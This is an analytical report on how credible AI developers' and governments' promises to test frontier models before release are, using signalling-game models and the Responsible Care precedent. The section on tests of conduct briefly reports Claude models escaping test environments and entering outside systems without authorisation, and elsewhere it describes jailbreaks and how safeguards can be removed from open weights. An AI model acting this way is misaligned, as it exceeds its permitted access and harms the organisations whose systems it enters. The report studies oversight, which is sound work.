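# The credibility of promises by AI companies and governments to test AI systems before release

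## What has been promised, and what testing before release involves

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. Developers cannot tell from a new model's design what it will be able to do, so they or someone else must try it out. Since 2023, the companies that build the most powerful models (usually called frontier models) have publicly promised several times to do this, and governments have promised to test models themselves or help others do so. Such a public promise counts here as a commitment whether or not any law enforces it. All the commitments in this section are voluntary.

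Most people with a stake in the outcome of AI testing never see the tests. They hear the promise to test and may later read a system card, the document in which a developer reports a released model's tests and risks. The promise is credible to the extent that they have reason to believe it. This depends partly on what the promise covers, because "testing" can mean a set of quiz questions or a long laboratory experiment with volunteers.

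### The kinds of test

Much of the testing effort goes into finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability. In a primer on how companies might tie safeguards to such findings, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, considered the example of whether a model could stand in for an expert adviser to somebody building a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment, which is too dangerous to run, would give people with no relevant training some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model.

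Testers therefore use approximations of the real task. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but use a harmless substitute for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, learn from the transcripts which steps are hardest, and build quicker tests based on those steps. As of 2024, they most often asked the model chemistry and biology questions that were easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but testers need a harder test to find out whether one that does well is dangerous.

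Test results can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model that fails a task may succeed with a different prompt, further training or better tools, so a serious tester has to try to get its best performance. A model may also look capable because its training data contained the answers. To leave a margin for error, some developers act when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near.

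Red-teaming is a separate exercise in which a dedicated team tries to break a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the red team certifies the safeguards only if it tries to elicit dangerous behaviour and fails. The result holds only for the form in which the developer offers the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them may be able to undo the refusal training.

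In tests of conduct, evaluators check whether a model does harmful things that nobody asked it to do, such as copying itself or entering computer systems without permission. By the autumn of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A badly isolated test can therefore cause, even before release, the kind of harm it is meant to detect.

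The developer's own staff, an outside evaluator hired by the developer, or a government institute can do all this work. The two most important institutes here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a US Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI. The American centre was called CAISI in the spring of 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. An institute may get a different model from the one that customers will use. Developers frequently give the American centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. This lets evaluators measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide.

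### One test in detail

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows what a government test can involve. The evaluators began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

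Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps. The AI Security Institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

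From the model's three successes in ten attempts, the institute concluded only that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the evaluators could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. They also thought three in ten was probably too low, since performance was still improving when the token budget ran out. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment.

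The results changed when the AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the tests. This is a problem for anyone relying on a promise of testing, because a developer could test one version in good faith, continue training, release a much more capable version, and still truthfully say that it had tested the model.

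### The promises in order

The table lists the main commitments with their operative words. "None" in the deadline column means the signatories set no date for meeting the commitment.

| Date | Who promised, and to whom | Operative words | Deadline | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies, to the White House | "commit to internal and external red-teaming" | None | "Independent domain experts", no names |
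| November 2023 | Ten companies, ten countries and the EU, to one another, at Bletchley Park | "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing; governments "plan to" build capacity | None for companies | The new UK institute |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, to the UK and South Korean governments, at Seoul | "assess the risks", including before deployment; "commit not to develop or deploy" in the extreme case | Safety framework due by the 2025 summit in France | Outside evaluators "as appropriate", no names |
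| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI, to the US institute | Institute to "receive access to major new models" | Access before and after each release | The US institute |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, through an industry alliance | To conduct red-teaming for severe threats (English paraphrase) | None reported | None reported |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to the US centre | Centre "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" | Before release | The US centre |
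| 29 September 2026 | Six US companies, jointly with President Trump | "Implement robust internal controls"; work with an outside auditor | None | "Independent external auditor or evaluator", no names |
| 3 December 2026 | The same accord's signatories, to the White House | "Hire an external auditor"; "committed to" minimum internal standards | 31 December 2026 for the auditor; 31 January 2027 for the standards | Still no names |

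The first of these came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases within scope, with attention to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication and social harms such as bias. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, so a company releasing a model weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 was not bound by it. For the further companies that signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead used each company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison. By late 2024, sixteen companies had signed, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

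The commitments are also loose about timing. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted a summary in which the companies commit to security testing "before their release". The preamble to the full text also mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the detailed, numbered commitment has no such wording. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement.

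The gap between headline and text was wider at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government (2023) told the press, "Countries and companies developing frontier AI have agreed a ground-breaking plan". In the statement itself, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. They also agreed that tests of potentially harmful capabilities should take place both before and after deployment. Britain made the firmest commitment in the document. It had set up an institute whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

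The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are much more specific. The sixteen signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the large American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added more names by February 2025. Each company agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit, which gave outsiders a document and a deadline they could check. The commitments on outside involvement are weaker. The companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, according to the copy in AGORA,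 an archive of AI policy texts (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Three months later, in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda agreeing to give a named tester, the American institute, access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. Both companies later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. With the agreements of May 2026, every major American frontier developer had joined the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models unavailable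 to the public.

A month later, the president ordered another voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies made a similar promise by signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language on red-teaming close to that of the Seoul commitments. AGORA's archive entry, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories and summarises the testing commitment as "rigorous model testing". In July 2025, a state-linked research academy and its partners published an expanded framework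 that added frontier risks and international cooperation. Secrss (2025) reported that the academy planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and on verification through testing.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the most recent of these promises and contains the least about testing before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They undertook to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models "during training and deployment", alignment being the match between how a model behaves and what its developer intends. They also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, to bring in an outside auditor and to have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's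 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do that properly without testing any new model. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* listed other omissions: any standard for the auditor's qualifications or independence, any duty to publish the audits and any penalty.

The companies' promises were given dates on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to the White House's account, carried by CNA (2026), the companies "agreed to" form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and "committed to" having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board review is weaker, saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same January date. A missed date would be visible, unlike a breach of most of the earlier promises.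 The required content of the minimum standards had not been settled.

### Testing, letting others test, and withholding

A developer can make three different promises about testing, and they are easily confused. It may promise to test a model itself, to let people outside the company test it, or to withhold it if it fails. The last promise requires the developer to act on the results to its own disadvantage.

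A company can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. If it promised only to test, it could test a model thoroughly, learn that the model would help a novice build a weapon, and release it anyway without breaking its promise. The July 2023 commitments are mostly promises to test, with an added duty to publish the results.

Giving outsiders access to a model does not guarantee that their tests will affect its release. In 2024 the American institute said it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI "feedback" on possible safety improvements, and its 2026 announcement describes "voluntary product improvements". Neither announcement mentions a power to stop a release or a minimum testing period before one.

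The Seoul commitments are the only ones in which a large group of companies promised to hold something back. The companies said that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the texts, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. Several developers had published similar policies. According to the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place, and Anthropic committed to pausing deployment or development where its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", which could allow it to proceed without a pause.

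A promise to withhold dangerous models also depends on testing, because a developer can technically keep it by never looking hard enough to find the danger. The Carnegie Endowment's point about effort applies here, since a half-hearted test tends to produce a reassuring result.

Sixteen organisations signed the same promise at Seoul. Suppose some of them would run the tests and accept the delay, while others would skip any test they thought nobody would miss. Both kinds could sign, so an outsider reading the list that day could not have told which signatories would keep the promise.

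## When a promise can tell committed developers from the rest

Economists study this kind of problem with signalling games. In these games, a sender knows something about itself that a receiver would like to know. The sender says or does something, and the receiver then decides how to treat the sender. Here the sender is an AI developer, and the receivers are the customers, officials and members of the public who must decide how far to trust its promise.

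Game theorists call different kinds of sender "types". The two types here are committed developers, which would run the promised tests, and opportunistic developers, which would skip them if they expected to face no consequences. The receiver sees the promise but doesn't know which type of developer made it.

### Signals that cost some senders more than others

The idea of signalling came from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that an employer who could not observe applicants' ability before hiring could still judge it from their education. This could work even if education taught nothing useful, provided that abler people could acquire it with less effort or money. If it took everyone the same effort and money, applicants offered the same wages would all make the same choice about education, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

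In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose the required level is 1.5 units. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker gets it because he spends only 0.75 for the same raise. The employer finds that educated workers are worth more, so it has no reason to change its policy. Any required level between 1 and 2 units has the same result.

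In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs fit what senders do. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls an equilibrium separating if each type sends a different signal, and pooling if all types send the same one. Applied to testing, separation means that only committed developers make the promise, so the promise identifies them. Under pooling, both committed and opportunistic developers make it, so it doesn't help distinguish them. There can also be partial pooling, in which all the committed developers make the promise and some of the opportunistic ones do too.

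Costly signals can also fail to tell groups apart, because everyone may send them. Suppose Spence's employer assumes that anyone below a certain level of education is unproductive and that anyone above it is average. If the two groups are equal in size, all workers will buy the required education as long as it is less than half a unit, because going without would lose them more in wages than the education costs. Spence pointed out that such a job requirement can persist although it conveys no information. A safety pledge that every large developer signs, because refusing would look bad, could likewise persist without distinguishing committed developers from the rest.

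### Statements that cost nothing

Workers in Spence's model have to spend time and money on education to send their signal. Making a promise may take no more than a press release, which brings it closer to cheap talk, a statement that can be made without expense or penalty whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis of cheap talk, models a sender whose private information lies somewhere on a scale. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the information falls in. The closer the interests of sender and receiver, the more the sender can convey. Cheap talk can therefore be informative, but only if the sender has some reason to want the receiver to know the truth.

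Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a firm that has two jobs to offer and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. In one case, she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job if it is low. She therefore wants the firm to know her ability, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In the other case, the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor her work, so she wants that job whatever her ability. Because she would claim high ability either way, the firm learns nothing from the claim.

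A promise to test looks much more like the second situation, because committed and opportunistic developers both want outsiders to believe that the tests will happen. Farrell and Rabin observe that people usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If a developer would benefit from being believed whether or not it tested, outsiders who ask this have little reason to be confident in its promise.

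*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI companies. When two companies state the same ethical commitments, one sincerely and the other for show, outsiders cannot tell which is sincere. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. For example, only an agile gazelle can leap high when it sees a predator, but a harmless frog can copy the bright colours of a poisonous one. If a signal is easy to fake, making it more burdensome to send can discourage imitators, but too heavy a burden would deter honest senders as well.

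Promises differ from pure cheap talk because somebody may later discover that the developer broke them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models of cheap talk and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A promise to test falls between the two, because the developer can lie but may face consequences for it.

### A model of a promise to test

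A small model can show how much depends on that later payment. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's costs. Half of all developers are committed and half are opportunistic. Each developer decides whether to promise tests and, if it does, whether to run them. The model needs five quantities:

- B is what a developer gains if outsiders fully believe its promise, for instance in sales or goodwill. It is 100. If outsiders think there is only an even chance that the developer will keep the promise, the gain is 50.
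- kC is the net cost of real testing, including delay, to a committed developer. It is 10. The figure is low because such a developer places a value on what the tests find, and this offsets much of the expense.
- kO is the same net cost to an opportunistic developer, either 120 or 80 in the examples below.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that outsiders find out that a developer skipped a promised test.
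- F is the penalty for a developer that outsiders catch. It is 150, and the developer also loses the gain from its promise.

A developer that makes no promise gets zero. Outsiders know all these quantities but not which type a particular developer is. Their belief is about whether the tests will take place, whatever the developer's motives.

A committed developer that promises always tests. An opportunistic developer can stay silent for a payoff of 0, promise and test for a payoff of B − kO if outsiders fully believe it, or bluff by promising and skipping the tests. If it bluffs, it keeps B with probability 1 − q and pays F if detected, which has probability q, so its average payoff is (1 − q)B − qF. This is zero when q equals B/(B + F), which is 100/250, or 0.4. If q is any higher, bluffing loses money even when everybody believes the promise.

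This threshold depends on the penalty and on the gain from a believed promise. Without a penalty, outsiders would have to be certain of catching the bluffer. A penalty of 900 would lower the threshold to 0.1. If the gain rose to 300 and the penalty stayed at 150, the threshold would be two thirds. So the more outsiders reward developers for promising, the better they need to be at catching those who do not deliver.

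The table gives the opportunistic developer's payoffs in four situations. They allow for how far outsiders believe a promise in each.

| Detection probability | Opportunist's cost of testing | Payoff from testing | Payoff from bluffing | What opportunists do | Chance that a promise is kept | Share of all developers that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | −20 | −25 | Stay silent | 1 | Half |
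| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | −25 | Promise and test | 1 | All |
| 0.1 | 120 | −70 | 30 | Promise and skip the tests | 1/2 | Half |
| 1/3 | 120 | −45 | 0 | A third bluff, the rest stay silent | 3/4 | Half |

With a detection probability of 0.5 and a testing cost of 120, the opportunistic developer would lose whether it tested or bluffed, so it stays silent. The committed developer promises, tests and earns 90. This is separation, meaning that an outsider who hears a promise knows a committed developer made it.

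If testing costs the opportunist 80 instead, a promise that it keeps is worth 20, so it now promises and tests. Outsiders can rely on the promise but can no longer infer the developer's type from it. Spence noticed that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may similarly stop working as a signal.

At a detection probability of 0.1, with the cost back at 120, bluffing would be worth 75 if outsiders fully believed every promise. But outsiders know that half of the developers making the promise are opportunistic, so their belief stays at one half. Bluffing is still worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 150, or 30. The committed developers now earn 40 instead of 90 because outsiders can't tell them from the opportunistic ones, so it is in their own interest for outsiders to get better at detecting broken promises.

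Partial pooling, in which only some opportunists bluff, occurs when testing costs the opportunist 120 and the detection probability q is between 0.25 and 0.40. If q is one third and every opportunist bluffed, outsiders would put the chance of a kept promise at one half, and each bluff would lose about 17. If none bluffed, outsiders would fully believe promises, and a bluff would gain about 17. The only stable outcome between these is for just enough opportunists to bluff that bluffing breaks even. This happens when outsiders put the chance of a kept promise at 1.5q/(1 − q), which is 0.75 when q is one third. For that belief to be accurate, three in four promises must come from committed developers, so a third of the opportunists must be bluffing. The share of opportunists who bluff is about 56% when q is 0.30 and about 24% when q is 0.35.

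The lower limit of this range depends on how many developers are committed, but the upper limit, 0.40, does not. If four in five were committed, every opportunist would keep bluffing until the detection probability reached about 0.35, because opportunists gain more from a false promise when most of the industry is trustworthy.

This signalling game, like many others, has several equilibria. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) describes a version of Spence's model in which separation and pooling are both possible when the wage gain lies between the able worker's signalling cost and the less able worker's. Similarly, a general refusal to believe promises could keep even committed developers silent. The Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule for discarding implausible equilibria, can rule out this outcome. As Sobel explains it, a receiver who sees an unexpected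 signal should not attribute it to a type that could never gain by sending it. If the detection probability is 0.5 and testing costs the opportunist 120, only a committed developer could gain by making an unexpected promise, so outsiders should believe it. If the detection probability is 0.1, an opportunist could gain too, so outsiders can reasonably go on ignoring promises, and developers have no reason to make any.

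### Expensive announcements and visible penalties

The model only weakly supports treating the effort behind an announcement as evidence that the company means it, as people sometimes do. Suppose the detection probability is 0.1, testing costs the opportunist 120, and both kinds of developer must pay a fee to make the promise. If the promise is fully believed, it is worth 90 to a committed developer and 75 to a bluffer before the fee. A fee between 75 and 90 would therefore deter the bluffers, but it would leave committed developers with at most 15, compared with the 40 they would get by promising for free alongside the bluffers. (Spence's able workers can also end up worse off than if nobody signalled.) Raising the detection probability above 0.4 achieves the same separation and leaves committed developers with 90.

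If nobody detected skipped tests, a fee could not separate the two types. A fully believed promise would be worth 100 to the opportunist and 90 to the committed developer, who has to pay for the tests, so the committed developer would drop out first as the fee rose.

The consequences for a developer that breaks its word matter much more. Sobel gives the example of a framed degree in a doctor's office. Patients have some reason to take it at face value because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties, not because hanging it on the wall takes effort.

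However, outsiders must be able to see how much a developer would lose by breaking its promise. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studied what happens when they cannot. In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays or defaults and surrenders an endowment of fixed value. If the investor could see the endowment, a borrower with 0.75 or more could credibly offer a rate of 50%. A borrower with 0.24 could credibly offer only 20%, because at a higher rate the investor would lend less for fear of a default. When endowments are hidden, the poorer borrower could copy the 50% offer, take the larger loan and default. Li proves that, under the Intuitive Criterion, both borrowers end up with the terms that the poorer one would get if the investor could see its endowment.

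Li does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning suggests that contracts that would ruin a developer if it skipped a test add to its credibility only if outsiders know about them. The reasoning also points to a limit of the model above, in which developers can only make or refuse a single promise. Li's honest borrowers can distinguish themselves from the defaulters by offering a lower interest rate, because only someone who intends to pay the interest benefits from a lower rate. If AI developers could choose among stronger and weaker promises, they might similarly settle on one so modest that even the least committed would keep it.

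An expensive test can separate committed developers from opportunistic ones only if it costs the opportunistic ones more. In the model, the gain of 100 has to lie between the committed developer's cost of 10 and the opportunist's cost of 120. If testing cost both 120, neither would promise. If it cost both 10 and the detection probability were 0.5, both would promise and test. A large testing budget is therefore poor evidence of commitment unless there is reason to think an insincere company would have found the expense harder to bear.

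The difference in cost also may not come from sincerity. A rich company with a long lead over its rivals can afford a delay that would sink a smaller one. If a sincere but struggling developer faced a cost of 120, it would stay silent, and outsiders would mistake it for an opportunist. Rosenstock raises a related concern that costly signals may be incompatible with success in a competitive market.

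### Learning who is committed, and getting models tested

Being able to tell committed developers from opportunists does not lead to more testing in this model. When testing costs the opportunist 120, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.5 stops opportunists from making false promises, but they still release the same models untested. The share of developers that test stays at half. Outsiders do learn more about which developers test, which may help them choose whose products to use.

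Reducing the opportunist's cost to 80 while keeping the detection probability at 0.5 gets every developer to test, but then nobody can tell from the promise which developers would have tested without the threat of punishment. This result is clearly better for somebody who mainly worries about the release of a dangerous model. Somebody who has to trust a developer on something no test covers, such as how it would respond to an unforeseen danger, has more reason to care about the developer's type.

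Reducing the cost of testing is not enough if nobody checks. At a detection probability of 0.1, an opportunist with a testing cost of 80 still earns 30 by bluffing and would lose 30 by testing. If outsiders fully believe a developer, testing is better for it than skipping when q(B + F) is greater than kO. With a cost of 80, that requires a detection probability above 0.32. Stopping bluffing requires 0.40 when the opportunist's only alternative is silence. The threshold is lower here because a developer that can profit from an honest promise has less to gain by bluffing.

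Rosenstock doubts that the credibility of commitments is the right thing to study, because asking for commitments makes everyone want the benefits of making them without the burden of following through. Rosenstock suggests that it may be more useful to look for other evidence that a company is trustworthy. This objection is a good one if the aim is to learn whether a developer is trustworthy, but it is weaker if the aim is to have a particular model tested, since an untrustworthy developer will also test when skipping the test would leave it worse off than testing.

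### What the model leaves out

In the model, a developer either tests or does not, but a real developer could ask its AI system a few easy questions and report that it had kept its promise. Suppose this token test costs 5 and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a thorough one. Even if outsiders believed only half of all promises, an opportunist would earn 45 by making the promise and running the token test. A 0.5 probability of detecting skipped tests would not deter the opportunist. Outsiders would also need to detect bad tests, which is presumably much harder than detecting skipped ones.

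The model also covers a single promise about a single release. Spence limited his analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honest signalling. That reasonably describes job applicants, but frontier developers release one model after another. *The Confidence Game* (2026) surveys economic research on senders who expect to meet the receiver again. It reports that they may communicate more honestly to build credibility, though concern for their future careers can either help or harm the receiver. Li's result also applies to a one-off interaction, and Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion about whether hidden commitment power matters.

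Finally, the model assumes that developers never change type. A real company may get new owners or face a faster rival between making a promise and finishing an AI system. Suppose an opportunist promises tests when they would cost it 80, and intends to run them, but a competitor's launch then raises the cost of delay to 130. It can no longer choose not to promise. At a detection probability of 0.5, it would now lose 30 by testing and 25 by skipping the tests, so it skips them.

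A developer that could bind itself in advance would avoid this. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025) analysed senders who can fix a procedure before they learn the facts of a case. In their example, an organisation that decides each complaint as it comes dismisses all of them, including the valid ones, because redress is expensive. If it can bind itself to a procedure, it will in some circumstances uphold some of the valid complaints. A developer that has made only a voluntary promise can still reconsider when the delay becomes expensive.

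## The sceptical view: a promise to test costs nothing to make

A developer gives up very little by promising to test if it can drop the promise as soon as testing becomes expensive. Sceptics start from this point, and they don't need to show that any AI company is lying. In the model above, opportunistic developers promise freely when outsiders are unlikely to catch them breaking their word, and sceptics argue that AI companies have made their promises in much the same conditions.

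### Wording that nobody can show to be false

A former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, made this criticism of the White House Accord. CFIUS negotiates agreements that oblige companies to reduce such risks, and by law these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official judged the Accord by the same requirements in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

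The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls and audits. According to the former official, any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed companies should hire one. The official preferred "will" or "shall", but found "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards.

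The criticism of the verbs goes slightly too far. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes a later sentence in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that signed this would break its word if it never hired an auditor.

The bigger problem is that the companies' commitments are vague. The Accord requires "robust" controls but doesn't define "robust", and the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord doesn't specify a testing method. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

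Something similar happened after companies promised in July 2023 to reward outsiders for reporting flaws in their systems. A year later, the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the promise was worded so vaguely that such a scheme arguably complied. In the model, the detection probability is zero if no conduct counts as a breach, however closely outsiders look.

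Companies and governments can make a vague promise more precise later. The White House did this for part of the Accord when it announced dates in December 2026, and the Seoul commitments of 2024 were more specific than those of 2023. But promises can also become vaguer. The former CFIUS official, for example, considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. The companies are supposed to work out the Accord's standards among themselves, so an opportunistic developer would have a say in how precise its own promise becomes.

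### Promising what companies already did

Lawyers at Slaughter and May, commenting on the July 2023 commitments, welcomed the companies' public promise to test their models but pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming models before release. If so, every signatory could keep its promise without changing anything. An outsider who later confirmed that a company had tested a model would not know whether it had done so because of the promise. The promise also would not distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones, since in the theoretical model both types promise tests that require little of them.

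Even if a company already meets a public promise on the day it signs, the promise gives employees and outside critics a standard to cite if the company later cuts back on testing. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower from the company told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

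The standard is more useful when it is specific. The 2023 commitments mention self-replication, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta had to explain that it tested instead for autonomous hacking, which it said could be a precursor to self-replication. The commitments set no minimum length for testing, so it is much harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise by testing GPT-4o for only a week. Critics also need to know what happened in the tests. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders didn't know what the companies were looking for in their red-teaming or what they found.

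### Who joined Responsible Care

Sceptics also worry that easy promises appeal most to companies with something to hide. The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry, which launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for years, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much.

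Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) examined the programme in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

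King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

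Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, operated in dirtier parts of the industry, were larger or had better-known names. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They therefore advised caution about claiming that membership made firms worse, but were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

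The finding about who joined supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. The programme was compulsory for members of a trade association founded in 1872, so most of the first participants had presumably joined the association for other reasons. Firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the relationship was weaker. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join or that clean ones left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

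Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later criticised King and Lenox's method. Few firms joined or left during the period, which made the effect of joining hard to estimate, and some production data was unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from other differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, they used facts about each firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. They found that, on average, membership did not reduce pollution for a given size of plant. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air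 pollution by 7–9%, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction.

Their results also suggest a more innocent reason for joining. Firms that found it hardest to cut pollution tended to sign up, possibly to learn from others. But a customer who took membership as a sign of a clean factory would still have been misled.

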